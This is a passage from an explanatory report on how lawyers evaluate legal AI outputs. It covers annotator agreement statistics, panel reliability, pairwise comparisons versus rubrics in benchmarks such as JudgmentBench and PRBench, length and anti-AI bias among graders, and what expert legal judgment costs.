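Training can raise agreement, but it doesn't eliminate disagreement. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning*, Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues (2023) had four senior law students classify paragraphs from US Supreme Court opinions as "formal" reasoning, which applies rules mechanically, "grand" reasoning, which considers social and economic consequences, or neither. The students practised for weeks, discussed the paragraphs they disagreed on and revised their instructions. Agreement rose after the team added a chart that broke the decision into simpler questions, but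 Krippendorff's alpha for the task was still only 0.63.

An even more abstract task produced lower agreement. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three people with legal training answered 14 questions about each of 220 Supreme Court opinions. One question was whether an opinion leaned towards natural law, which ties law to morality, or legal positivism, which ties it to the decisions of recognized authorities. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time, but Fleiss's kappa was only 0.47, which implies that they would have agreed about 41% of the time by chance.

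### When lawyers nearly matched

In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) report much higher agreement. They turned Korean court judgments into lists of the issues each court decided, then asked language models to predict the outcomes. Seven licensed lawyers, working in two separate groups, graded the models' answers for 44 cases containing 300 issues. For each issue, they recorded whether the answer raised it and whether the answer's conclusion matched the court's. Krippendorff's alpha between the two groups was 0.87, well above the 0.67 that researchers commonly recommend as a minimum.

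Several things made it easier for the lawyers to agree. The court had already decided every issue, so they only had to compare the model's conclusion with the court's. Under a written guide, they had to accept any legally equivalent argument but reject a conclusion with the wrong sum or the wrong starting date for interest. Lee and colleagues had also excluded cases that were likely to depend on a judge's discretion, such as those on compensation for pain and suffering.

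The alpha is based on each answer's total score out of 10, which can hide disagreement over individual issues. If one group gives credit for raising issue 3 but not issue 4, and the other does the reverse, their totals are the same. Half of the points depend on whether the model predicted the court's final order, which is usually easy to check. The result is good evidence that lawyers can apply a detailed answer key consistently, but it doesn't show that they would have written the same key.

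Nagl collected further figures from tests of legal AI. In LEXam, which uses Swiss law exams, three experts who scored models' answers agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.49. In BenGER, which uses German case problems, three reviewers who didn't see each other's grades had an intraclass correlation of 0.63. Attorneys working on Legal Research Bench had a kappa of 0.64, even though they applied yes/no criteria. The rows in the table use different measures, so small differences between them mean little.

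| Task | Who judged | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the philosophy behind court opinions | Three law-trained annotators | Fleiss's kappa | 0.47 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Score models' answers to Swiss exams | Three experts | Weighted kappa | 0.49 | Nagl |
| Grade contracts essays | 16 or 17 law professors | Intraclass correlation | 0.58 | Klein and Hart |
| Classify reasoning in court opinions | Four law students | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.63 | Thalken and colleagues |
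| Grade German case solutions | Three reviewers | Intraclass correlation | 0.63 | Nagl |
| Apply yes/no criteria to legal research | Attorneys | Kappa | 0.64 | Nagl |
| Compare predictions with a court's rulings | Two groups of lawyers | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.87 | Lee and colleagues |

### What a panel adds

A developer can get more reliable scores by averaging several lawyers. Treat each grade as the quality of the answer plus the grader's own error. In the contracts study, 58% of the variation in a single professor's grades would then come from quality and 42% from error. Averaging *n* professors leaves the quality part unchanged but divides the error part by *n*. If one grader's reliability is *r*, the panel's reliability is therefore:

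*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For three professors, that is (3 × 0.58) / (1 + 2 × 0.58), or about 0.81.

| Number of graders | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 17 | 0.96 |

Going from one grader to three improves reliability more than going from three to seventeen. The formula also matches Klein and Hart's result for the whole panel, whether that panel had 16 or 17 members.

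This calculation, the Spearman-Brown formula, assumes that the graders are equally reliable and that their errors are unrelated. The second assumption fails when graders discuss an answer first, see each other's scores, or share the same training and blind spots. If every professor overrates long essays, the formula treats that bias as a real difference in quality. The 0.96 means that another panel of similar professors would probably produce nearly the same grades, not that the grades are right.

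The formula also holds only if the new answers vary in quality as much as the old ones did. Klein and Hart's essays came from 16 law schools and probably ranged from poor to excellent. Answers from two leading language models may be much closer in quality. If quality varied half as much, a single professor's reliability would fall from 0.58 to about 0.26, even if the professor graded just as carefully. Three professors together would reach about 0.51. A developer who wants to tell two good models apart may therefore need a larger panel than an exam board does.

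### Why lawyers disagree

Some disagreement comes from simple mistakes, such as overlooking a sentence on the ninth page or clicking the wrong box. A developer can estimate how often this happens by giving lawyers some of the same answers again a few weeks later and checking how often they contradict themselves. Averaging several lawyers' ratings works well against these mistakes because they are mostly unrelated from one lawyer to the next.

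Lawyers can also agree on which answers are better but differ in *severity*, or how strictly they score. This does little harm if everyone grades every model. But if a strict lawyer grades all of model A's answers and a lenient one grades all of model B's, model B will look better than it is. Exam boards deal with this by having graders practise on the same scripts, then slipping in scripts with known scores to check whether anyone has become stricter or more lenient.

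Unclear instructions cause disagreement that better lawyers or larger panels won't fix. If a developer asks whether an answer is "risky", one lawyer may consider the risk that the user loses her home, and another the risk that the company gets sued. The students agreed more after Thalken and colleagues introduced their chart, which suggests that some of the earlier disagreement came from the instructions. Three Thai bar examiners also agreed much more where their grading rules were explicit.

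Two careful lawyers can also read the same clear instructions, understand every fact and still disagree because the courts haven't settled the question. A score or label alone doesn't show whether a disagreement comes from unsettled law or a mistake, so annotators need to give reasons. An annotator who writes "I missed the second notice" has made a mistake that needs correcting, but one who writes "the appeal courts are split on whether email counts as notice" has given useful information about the law.

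### Grading answers that differ but are both defensible

German examination law has rules for this last situation, because a bad grade can keep someone out of a profession. Two 1991 decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court bar examiners from marking a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently, with weighty reasons. Nagl explains that this protects the candidate's conclusion but does not guarantee full marks, so a defensible answer can still lose points for weak arguments.

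In its guide for law graders, Goethe University Frankfurt similarly warns that model solutions often contain only one possible approach, and that a well-reasoned answer can earn a good grade even if it takes another. If many students have taken an approach that the solution doesn't cover, the university suggests asking the exam's author how to grade it.

These answers are hard to score. Suppose an exam awards four points for deciding whether a contract is valid and six for deciding whether someone broke it. A student argues persuasively that the contract is void, so there is nothing to break. She would lose points for a defensible conclusion if she were scored out of ten, but could get full marks for less than half the work if she were scored out of four. Nagl proposes that the examiner plan for both routes in advance and give students a comparable chance to earn points on each.

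If the student was wrong about the contract, German courts don't allow the examiner to deduct points again for later reasoning that is wrong only because of that mistake. Any new mistake she makes counts separately.

These rules are meant to protect candidates, but developers of language models also have a practical reason to follow them. If graders mark down every answer that departs from the model solution, a model trained on their scores may learn to present one side of an unsettled question as the law. Law professors seem to value more balanced answers. When Linn, Klein and Hart (1970) re-examined the contracts essays in *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades*, they found that high grades went with writing about the major issues and arguing both sides.

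### Should developers average disagreement away?

There are good reasons to combine lawyers' judgments. A reward model trained on one lawyer's choices could spread that lawyer's quirks to millions of answers, while an average of several lawyers' choices is steadier. Developers also need to decide whether one version of a model is better than another, and a panel can give them a usable score even when nobody has time to investigate every disagreement.

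The average of several lawyers' scores can describe a view that none of them holds. If three lawyers give an answer 9 out of 10 because they accept its reading of a statute, and three give it 1 because they reject that reading, the average is 5, the same as if all six had found the answer mediocre. The developer would want to know about the split, since the best answer might explain both readings.

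A majority of annotators can also be wrong about the law, because annotators don't make law as courts and legislatures do. Five lawyers who haven't heard about last month's ruling can outvote the one who has, and five generalists can outvote the only specialist in the user's state. Courts with several judges also decide by majority, but their authority makes their decisions binding, and dissenting judges can publish their reasons.

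Voting on each issue separately can produce a contradiction. Suppose three lawyers check a chatbot's claim that a customer would win her case. She wins only if there was a valid contract and the company broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Does the customer win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lawyer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Lawyer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

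Each of the three lawyers reasons consistently, but under the majority labels the customer meets both conditions for winning and still loses. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. A developer that stores only the majority labels would train its model on an argument that none of the lawyers made.

Zheng and colleagues handled disagreement between annotators differently depending on the question. Each case in their test set had a majority opinion and a dissent, and the annotators recorded whether each opinion answered the main legal question yes or no. These labels could be right or wrong, so a law professor settled any disagreements. The questions about legal philosophy were partly subjective, so the researchers kept all three annotators' labels and let later users decide how to combine them.

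When a student was unsure about a paragraph, Thalken and colleagues took the more conventional approach of discussing it as a team and settling the label by majority vote. They did this for only 101 of the 2,748 paragraphs, but those 101 included 11% of the paragraphs that ended up labelled "formal". Anyone who trains a model on the final labels can't tell which paragraphs were harder to classify.

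Developers can also accept a range of grades, or several labels, as correct. Nagl cites research in which AI judges performed up to 31% worse when researchers selected them by comparing their answers with a single forced label. But an annotator's mistake can then pass for a legitimate minority view if developers accept several labels. A reasonable rule is to keep a minority label only if the lawyer can support it with a legal authority or a serious argument.

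### Biases that lawyers share

Lawyers can agree with one another and all be biased. Nagl reports that law grades tend to rise with length and legal jargon, and that graders give grades closer to one they have already seen. The labels that Escher and colleagues showed their attorneys may have had a similar effect.

Lawyers may also rate a document lower because they think an AI wrote it. For *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, researchers in Czechia showed 33 lawyers and 42 law students two short documents acknowledging a debt for unpaid rent. People had written both, and both met the legal requirements, but the researchers labelled one as AI-generated and the other as human-crafted. They swapped the labels for about half of the participants.

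On a scale of 1 to 5, participants gave documents an average of 4.69 for correctness when they were labelled as human-written and 4.21 when they were labelled as AI-generated. Of the 75 participants, 35 gave the higher score to the document labelled as human-written, seven to the one labelled as AI-generated, and 33 rated the two equally. The gap was smaller among lawyers, whose averages were 4.55 and 4.24, than among students, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

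The label had about as much influence as the document itself. Participants generally preferred the longer document, which explained the debt in more detail. When it had the human label, it scored 4.87 for correctness, against 4.00 for the shorter one. When the labels were reversed, the two documents scored about the same, at 4.44 and 4.50.

The study used one simple type of document in early 2024, and lawyers who have since grown used to AI drafts may react differently. Showing the two labels side by side may also have encouraged people to look for a difference. Still, every participant judged text that a human had written, so worse machine writing can't explain the lower scores for the AI label.

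Measures of agreement can't reveal this kind of bias. If every lawyer takes half a point off for AI authorship, their scores match just as well as they would without the penalty. The penalty may not matter when lawyers compare two models, because it applies to both. It matters much more when they compare a model's answer with one that a lawyer wrote. Developers can hide the source, but style may still reveal it. In Schneiders and colleagues' study, even lay people could identify the lawyer's answer somewhat more often than chance.

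## Should lawyers compare answers or score them against a rubric?

Lawyers rank answers by overall quality faster and more accurately when they compare them in pairs than when they score each one against a rubric. That is the main result of JudgmentBench, which Yang and colleagues believe is the first public dataset in which specialists from one group used both methods on the same tasks. But much of the advantage may come from a preference for longer answers. Choosing between two answers also doesn't record what was wrong with the losing one, so rubrics are probably the better starting point for assessing legal risk, where one fault can outweigh everything else.

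### What each method records

When a lawyer compares two answers, the result is a single choice. The Bradley-Terry model turns many such choices into scores. It gives each answer i a number u_i, called its utility, and sets the chance that answer i beats answer j at:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_i − u_j)))

Two answers with the same utility each win half the time. A utility gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Conversely, a win rate of p implies a gap of ln(p / (1 − p)). The lawyers in JudgmentBench chose the answer from the higher quality level 66.9% of the time, which implies a gap of about 0.70.

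When a reward model learns from this formula, its score replaces the utility. If it scores one answer 0.70 above another and a lawyer prefers the lower-scoring one, training shifts the scores toward the lawyer's preference about twice as strongly as it would if the lawyer had preferred the higher-scoring one. Developers can also skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimization.

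A single choice doesn't show how much better the winner was. A lawyer who saw no difference and guessed may record the same choice as one who was appalled by the loser, so the model can estimate the size of the gap only from how often lawyers agree. The formula also uses only differences between utilities, so adding 5 to all of them doesn't change the result. Comparisons can therefore show that one answer is better than another, but not that either is good enough to send to a client.

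A rubric scores each answer separately. Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) explains how the company's lawyers built the tasks that JudgmentBench later borrowed. They turned time entries, the records in which lawyers describe the work they bill, into prompts, adding documents where needed. Each requirement in the rubric is worth points according to its importance, and the answer's score is the points earned minus the points deducted, divided by the total available. An answer that earns 15 of 20 points and loses 2 scores 65%.

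Harvey interprets this percentage as the share of a lawyer-quality work product that the model has completed. This interpretation is generous, because an answer that scores 65% may take longer to repair than to rewrite from scratch. The company calculates a separate score for sources. For example, if the rubric requires the answer to state that a termination fee is $10 million, the source score depends on whether the answer cites the document that proves it.

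Yang and colleagues cite research finding that models rewarded with rubric scores followed instructions better than models trained on preferences. However, much of the work on rubrics assumes that a rubric generated from a reference answer is about as informative as an expert-written one. Yang and colleagues consider this an open question in fields such as law, where experts may dispute the reference answer itself. They didn't train any models, so their results concern how well each method measures quality rather than which one produces a better chatbot.

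### How JudgmentBench compared the methods

Yang and colleagues recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large American law firms, and the other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a company that supplies expert data. Sixteen of the 30 tasks involved business transactions, and the other 14 involved litigation. The tasks included rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favour and drafting questions for a first interview with a defendant.

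To test the methods fairly, the researchers needed answers whose quality ranking didn't depend on either method. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels, labeled excellent, good, and intermediate. The prompt asked for the chosen level of analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment, and nuance. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience reviewed several ways of varying quality and found that this one realistically reflected differences among junior lawyers' work. The model wrote 50 versions of each answer at each level so that one unusual version couldn't determine the result.

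For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either compared all three pairs or scored each answer against Harvey's rubric. The method alternated from task to task, and no lawyer used both on the same task. Lawyers could skip tasks outside their expertise but couldn't declare a tie in a comparison. They produced 1,530 comparisons and 1,539 rubric scores, and the researchers valued this work at about $48,500.

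| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-level answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks with "excellent" ranked above "intermediate" | 97% | 57% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 when a method puts the three levels in the intended order, −1 when it reverses them, and 0 on average when the order is random. The researchers calculated it for each task after pooling all the lawyers' judgments, then averaged the 30 results. The win rate uses individual judgments and counts a tie in rubric scores as half a win.

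The rubrics did badly mainly because so many criteria didn't distinguish better answers from worse ones. When the researchers compared two answers of different quality on a single criterion, both got the same score about three-quarters of the time. When they compared an excellent answer with an intermediate one, the excellent answer scored higher on a given criterion 14.1% of the time and lower 10.5% of the time.

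Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice recovered the intended order less often than those with four to seven years, choosing the higher-level answer in 55.7% of comparisons versus 74.3%. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so they may have been unusual. But experienced lawyers may also have a different idea of excellence from the one in the prompt. For example, a partner with five minutes to read a memo may prefer the version with less nuance.

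The researchers also had eight LLM judges apply both methods, and all eight favored the higher-level answer more often when comparing. GPT-5.4 chose it 59.9% of the time when comparing and gave it the higher score 42.7% of the time when using the rubric. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 89.0% and 46.5%. This doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.8 judges legal work better than the lawyers, because the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the lawyers' pairs, and always choosing the longer answer would have beaten both the model and the lawyers. An earlier Claude model also wrote all the answers, and Claude Opus 4.8 may have similar standards for what makes an answer excellent.

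GPT-5.4's rubric scores ranked the excellent answer above the intermediate one on only 37% of tasks, partly because of deductions. Without deductions, the figure was 83%. Excellent answers earned more positive points than intermediate ones on average (10.3 versus 9.4), but they also lost more to deductions (3.0 versus 1.9), which more than cancelled the gain. GPT-5.4 may have deducted points unfairly, but longer answers also contain more statements that can be wrong.

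### How unreliable choices can produce a reliable ranking

A win rate of 66.9% is modest for one lawyer, since guessing would give 50%. The rank correlation is much higher because each pair of levels received about 17 judgments per task. If each judgment has a 67% chance of being right and the mistakes are independent, a majority of the 17 will be right about 93% of the time. When Yang and colleagues fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the actual choices, it ordered the levels correctly in about 91% of cases, close to that prediction.

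Pooling judgments improves accuracy much less when the method is barely better than chance. At a win rate of 54.2%, the majority of 17 judgments would be right only about 64% of the time. The rubric averages did worse than that, ordering about 57% of the pairs correctly. More lawyers wouldn't help if the criteria reward something other than the intended quality.

Agreement between the lawyers was also modest. Their choices matched the majority of the other lawyers who had judged the same task and levels in 66.2% of cases, where coin tosses would match about half the time. Compared two at a time, the lawyers agreed 55.3% of the time. Two independent lawyers who were each right 66.9% of the time would agree about 55.7% of the time, so the result is consistent with most mistakes being unrelated. This is only a rough check, because the lawyers usually saw different versions of the answers, and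 the researchers couldn't measure agreement on identical pairs of answers.

Seventeen lawyers who spend two minutes each can tell a developer fairly dependably which of two models writes better memos. But that dependability comes from combining their choices. A developer who relies on one lawyer's choice between one pair of answers will be wrong about a third of the time, even by JudgmentBench's own definition of quality.

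### Did the lawyers just prefer longer answers?

Excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones, so a lawyer could usually have picked the excellent answer just by choosing the longer one. To test whether length was driving the choices, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons they had already made. The excellent answers stayed the same, but the model rewrote the intermediate ones to be longer. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the intermediate one 500, the new intermediate answer had about 1,500.

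The excellent answers had won 70.3% of these comparisons the first time. Now they won 43.7%. To separate length from everything else, the researchers assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter later hurt it. If Q is the advantage from everything except length and L is the advantage from length, then:

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

This makes L 13.3 percentage points and Q 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage (margin of error roughly 44% to 94%). If length were balanced, the excellent answer would win about 57% of the time.

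The researchers reply that length may be part of quality, because careful legal work often covers exceptions and competing readings. Rewriting an answer to reach a target length may also have changed its substance. And in the original comparisons, lawyers chose the higher-level answer about as often in the pairs closest in length (64.0%) as in those furthest apart (65.7%).

These points are reasonable, but the last one doesn't rule out a bias, since a lawyer might favour whichever answer looks longer, regardless of how much longer it is. The practical consequences are large either way. At 57% accuracy, a panel would need about 110 independent judgments per pair, rather than 17, to be right 93% of the time. The 57% is close to the 54.2% win rate for rubrics, although that rate covers a different mix of answers and the researchers didn't adjust it for length. Developers collecting preferences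 should therefore match answers for length where they can, or at least check how often the longer one wins.

### Was the test fair to rubrics?

The three quality levels came from instructions to a model, which raised or lowered all six dimensions together. A real answer may spot every issue but quote the contract carelessly, or be precise but cover only half the issues. It is probably easier to judge an answer's overall quality accurately when its quality is similar on every dimension.

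Yang and colleagues acknowledged this and ran a further test using answers with mixed strengths. GPT-5.4 chose the better answer 58% of the time when comparing and 45% when using the rubric, about the same difference as before. No lawyers took part. The researchers considered using answers by human lawyers of different seniority, but would have needed a way to establish which were better, the problem they were trying to avoid.

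Another possibility is that these rubrics were poor. Nagl, whose review of legal grading otherwise favours rubrics, objects that nobody had validated them against graded answers. Nagl also points out that real answers differ in which issues they cover, and that rubrics are best at capturing this difference. The researchers concede that better rubrics might have done better. But they found that lawyers' scores were spread widely rather than bunched at the top, and that dropping the deductions barely changed the lawyers' results. Of the 84 items they examined from five of the rubrics, 67 matched one of the six dimensions, mostly completeness.

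A match on completeness doesn't help much with judgment or nuance. Some rubrics were also very short. One, for a question about which form a company must file for a contested proxy statement, had only two criteria. An excellent and an intermediate answer that both name the right form could easily tie, and for a client who only needs the form, the tie may be correct. JudgmentBench counts such a tie as half a failure because one answer was prompted to be better.

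There are still good reasons to expect comparisons to work well. Psychologists have argued since the 1920s that people compare two things more reliably than they score one. Yang and colleagues add that lawyers may recognize persuasiveness or strategic judgment without being able to write it down as a criterion. Their experiment can't show which explanation is right, and a bias towards longer answers would be a problem either way.

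### What rubrics offer that a choice doesn't

As in the example of the tenant withholding rent, a rubric shows a developer what to fix because it records the lawyer's reasons, which a simple choice between answers leaves out. Nagl makes a similar argument about exams, where comparing students ranks them but gives them no feedback and no grade that would stay the same in a different group.

This makes rubrics easier to audit. A reviewer can check whether each criterion states the law correctly, whether the judge applied it correctly and whether the points are sensible. A rubric makes disagreement visible but doesn't necessarily remove it. Agreement was 0.87 among Korean lawyers who worked from a detailed answer key, but only 0.442 for JudgmentBench's rubric scores in the 206 cases where several lawyers happened to score the same answer.

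Developers can also reuse a rubric. An LLM judge can apply the one lawyers have already written to each new model, whereas comparisons have to be collected again. If a court changes a legal rule, a lawyer can rewrite the criterion based on it. Old preferences are harder to correct, because nobody can tell which ones depended on the old rule.

### How PRBench's lawyers write a rubric

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), built by the data company Scale AI, is one of the largest public collections of legal rubrics. For it, 182 professionals wrote 500 tasks in law and 600 in finance. Everyone who worked on the legal tasks had a law degree. They based their questions on what they, their colleagues or their clients would really ask, and wrote 47% of the legal questions from a non-expert's point of view. About 30% of all the tasks are conversations with several turns.

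After writing a question, the lawyer lists 10 to 30 criteria for the final answer. Each must be either true or false of the answer, test only one thing and contain everything a grader needs to apply it. "The answer cites *Glik v. Cunniffe*" meets these requirements, but "The answer discusses the relevant case law" does not, because a grader would have to know which cases are relevant. The criteria should also cover everything in a perfect answer without counting the same mistake twice.

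The lawyer then categorizes each criterion by importance before choosing its weight, which is meant to make the weights more consistent. Essential points earn 8 to 10, important ones 4 to 7, and useful extras 1 to 3. Faults carry negative weights on the same scale, down to −10 for an error that makes the answer invalid, harmful or unethical. The score is the sum of the weights of all criteria the answer meets, including the negative ones, divided by the sum of all positive weights.

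Each criterion also belongs to one of eight legal categories. Most categories concern the quality of the answer, such as its legal accuracy, application of the law to the facts, and practical usefulness. One covers risk and ethics, including whether the answer avoids unsafe advice and respects the rules against unauthorized practice of law. A developer can therefore score risk and ethics separately.

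A second expert reviews and edits the work, and software checks that the criteria follow the rules. Finally, another expert who didn't write the task marks each criterion as justified or not. These experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria, a high rate, but judging existing criteria is easier than noticing a missing one. When two experts used the criteria to grade models' answers to 101 tasks in law and finance, they often disagreed about whether an answer met them, even though the criteria were designed to be objective (Cohen's kappa was 0.589).

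One published example shows how difficult the rules are to follow. A lawyer in New Hampshire asks how to defend a client who filmed a police officer during a warrantless search and now faces a felony wiretapping charge. The rubric gives 10 points for citing *Glik*, a federal appeals decision on filming the police, and 3 for suggesting that the lawyer approach the prosecutor before filing a motion. But three criteria, worth 8 points each, depend on whether the officer could reasonably expect his words to stay private. An answer that gets this wrong could lose 24 points for largely one mistake, even though the rules forbid counting the same mistake twice.

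### How GDPval has professionals compare work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) shows that a comparison can take time and include an explanation. OpenAI had experienced professionals in 44 occupations write tasks based on their own work, along with the finished product that a professional would deliver. A former law firm partner praised the legal tasks for their "ambiguous fact patterns" and realistic reference documents, and noted that they included business goals as well as legal issues.

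To compare a model's work with a professional's, OpenAI gave other experts in the same occupation the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. The experts ranked the pieces and wrote detailed reasons. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. In JudgmentBench, a comparison took about two minutes, and the instructions told lawyers that they usually didn't need to read long documents in full. In two minutes, a lawyer can form an impression of a memo but can't check what it says about a 100-page contract.

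Agreement between graders was still only 71%, on a measure that gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. The half credit makes this figure hard to compare with JudgmentBench's 66.2%. The 71% also covers every occupation in GDPval, from nurses to real estate brokers, and the public part of the dataset has only five tasks per occupation, too few to show much about legal work. Patwardhan and colleagues also warn that graders may have recognized some models by their style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

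The researchers could tell from the written reasons, but not from the choices alone, that experts most often rejected work by Claude, Gemini and Grok for not following instructions, and work by GPT-5 for poor formatting. The rankings also didn't show how bad the losing work was, so the researchers asked other experts to rate the severity of GPT-5's losses. Most often, the work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 3% of the losses were "catastrophic", which included work that recommended fraud or insulted a customer. The rankings had counted each of these as one loss, the same as work rejected for poor formatting.

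Harvey now uses both methods. In 2025 it added a system in which experts compare the outputs of different products. De la Roche (2025), in *Introducing BigLaw Bench*, presented this system as a complement to Harvey's formal benchmarks. The company converts the experts' choices into Elo scores, which come from chess and are essentially Bradley-Terry utilities on a different scale. Harvey's *How We Use ELO Scores to Build Better Legal AI* reports that lawyers prefer its assistant to general-purpose models more than 70% of the time, which corresponds to a utility gap of at least 0.85. Harvey has an interest in that result because it sells the assistant, but combining the methods makes sense, since the company can use comparisons to learn whether a new version is better and rubrics to help find out why.

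### Which method suits legal risk?

Yang and colleagues tested legal quality. Nobody appears to have run the same experiment for legal risk, so the answer for risk is based on reasoning rather than measurement.

Suppose an employer asks two models for a letter dismissing a worker who has complained about unpaid overtime. One writes a blunt letter, and the other writes a courteous one that explains the final payment. A lawyer asked to choose would probably pick the courteous letter, but both may be evidence of unlawful retaliation. The Bradley-Terry model would give the courteous letter a higher utility, but because only differences in utility matter, no number of such choices would show that neither letter should be sent. The developer could address this by including a fixed, barely acceptable answer and checking which answers beat it, but the lawyers would still have to agree on what counts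 as barely acceptable.

Pooling the lawyers' preferences adds to the problem, because a majority can outvote the only specialist. If 16 lawyers prefer a well-written answer and the specialist rejects it because the appeal deadline is wrong, the pooled ranking will still favor that answer.

An ordinary rubric has a different weakness, because it lets merits make up for a fatal fault. In PRBench's wiretapping example, the positive criteria are worth more than 140 points. The largest penalty the scheme allows is 10 points, so an otherwise perfect answer with a harmful error could still score about 93%. Something similar happened in a Polish study that Nagl describes. An LLM judge, given an examination committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, scored three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 out of 100. The committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, scoring them between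 8 and 37.

The scoring rule can fix this. In their study of contract clauses, Narayanan and Singh let the worst score decide the grade. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark goes further and passes an agent on a task only if it meets all the criteria. *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes it as a test of whether AI agents can produce legal work from a client's files. It has more than 1,200 tasks and 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task (ClawdBytes, *Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*, 2026). Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark itself, and the main result it reports is the share of tasks a model passes.

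That rule prevents good formatting from offsetting a wrong deadline, but it also fails a task for missing any one criterion, however minor. If an agent met each of 60 criteria 98% of the time, and its failures were unrelated, it would pass only about 30% of tasks. Most of the failed work might need just one small correction. Vals AI therefore also reports the share of individual criteria that models meet. To judge legal risk, a developer would also need to know which criteria a model missed.

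It would be better to judge whether an answer is acceptable separately from how good it is. Lawyers would first agree on a short list of faults that make an answer unacceptable whatever its merits, such as inventing a court order, giving the wrong filing deadline or helping a landlord discriminate. A lawyer would check each answer for these faults, and only answers without them would be compared for quality. Nagl notes that examiners disagree about which errors alone should fail a candidate, so lawyers would have to argue over the list, but it is better to do that once, in advance, than to have each lawyer decide without saying so in every comparison.

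A rubric can't list faults that nobody foresaw, so lawyers should also say whether anything else would stop them from sending the answer to a client, and why. One objection shouldn't automatically disqualify an answer. If each of 17 lawyers independently and wrongly objected to 5% of sound answers, about 58% of those answers would attract at least one objection. The written reasons would let a specialist check the legal authority behind each objection.

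Researchers could test this arrangement with pairs of answers matched for length, planting one serious fault in the better-written answer of each pair, such as a deadline changed from 30 days to 60. One group of lawyers would choose the better answer, a second would use an ordinary rubric, and a third would check for fatal faults first. The main measure would be how often each group favored the faulty answer.

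## What does legal expert judgment cost?

In 2026, companies that recruit lawyers to train AI models commonly advertised pay of $50 to $150 an hour. At $125 an hour, a lawyer who spends two minutes choosing between two answers costs about $4 per choice. The developer also pays for finding and training the lawyers, writing the prompts and checking the results.

### Advertised rates, earnings and the developer's bill

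Mercor advertises $55 to $150 an hour or more for lawyers. Recent generalist projects offered $55 to $135, while those in corporate law, compliance and intellectual property offered $100 to $150. Mercor's *Attorney / Legal Expert (Real Estate / Energy)* listing offers $50 to $150, with tiers for law clerks, associates and partners. Paralegals and land-title specialists can also apply, so the lower rates may not be for lawyers. A rival recruiter, DataAnnotation, advertises legal work from $50 an hour but pays by the task, so a slow reader would presumably earn less.

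A few listings go much higher. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that recruiters' top rates in particular listings were $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and $120 for software engineers. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* gives Mercor's average for that month as $110.

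The rate also depends on the platform. *The AI Training Rate Card* from AITraining.jobs tracks pay advertised on platforms' public job boards. In the four weeks to December 4, 2026, the median for law roles on 11 platforms ranged from $20 an hour at RWS TrainAI Community to $141 at IXO. Some of that gap may reflect where the platforms hire, but the range was also wide for jobs open to US residents in law, medicine and finance combined, from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. Red-teaming jobs open to US residents, most of which probably don't require a lawyer, had a median of $90. AITraining.jobs reported a median of $50 for all AI-training work.

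A lawyer's monthly earnings depend on paid hours as well as the advertised rate. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times feature, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of about $930 a week each. At $110 an hour, that would be between eight and nine paid hours a week. This is a rough figure for all professions, and if some contractors work full time, many others must get very little.

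Contractors may also work unpaid hours. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a general AI trainer on $15 an hour who did 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training in three months. With the same split, a lawyer on $100 an hour would effectively earn $75 an hour.

The developer pays more than the lawyer receives. The outside analyst selinasstack estimates in *Mercor* that the company keeps about 35% of what its clients pay. If so, a lawyer who receives $125 an hour costs the developer about $192.

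Mercor's accounts don't show whether that estimate is right. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* cites financial documents that put gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026. If Mercor kept 35%, its contractors received about $400 million, or $2.2 million a day, which is a little over half the daily payments reported in August. Either the business had grown very quickly by August or Mercor keeps less than 35%.

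### The price of one judgment

Yang and colleagues recorded median times for JudgmentBench of 1.92 minutes per comparison and 4.73 minutes per rubric score. Multiplying these times by an hourly rate gives the price per judgment. The last column below shows the price of 100,000 comparisons, each judged by three lawyers, which would take 9,600 hours in total.

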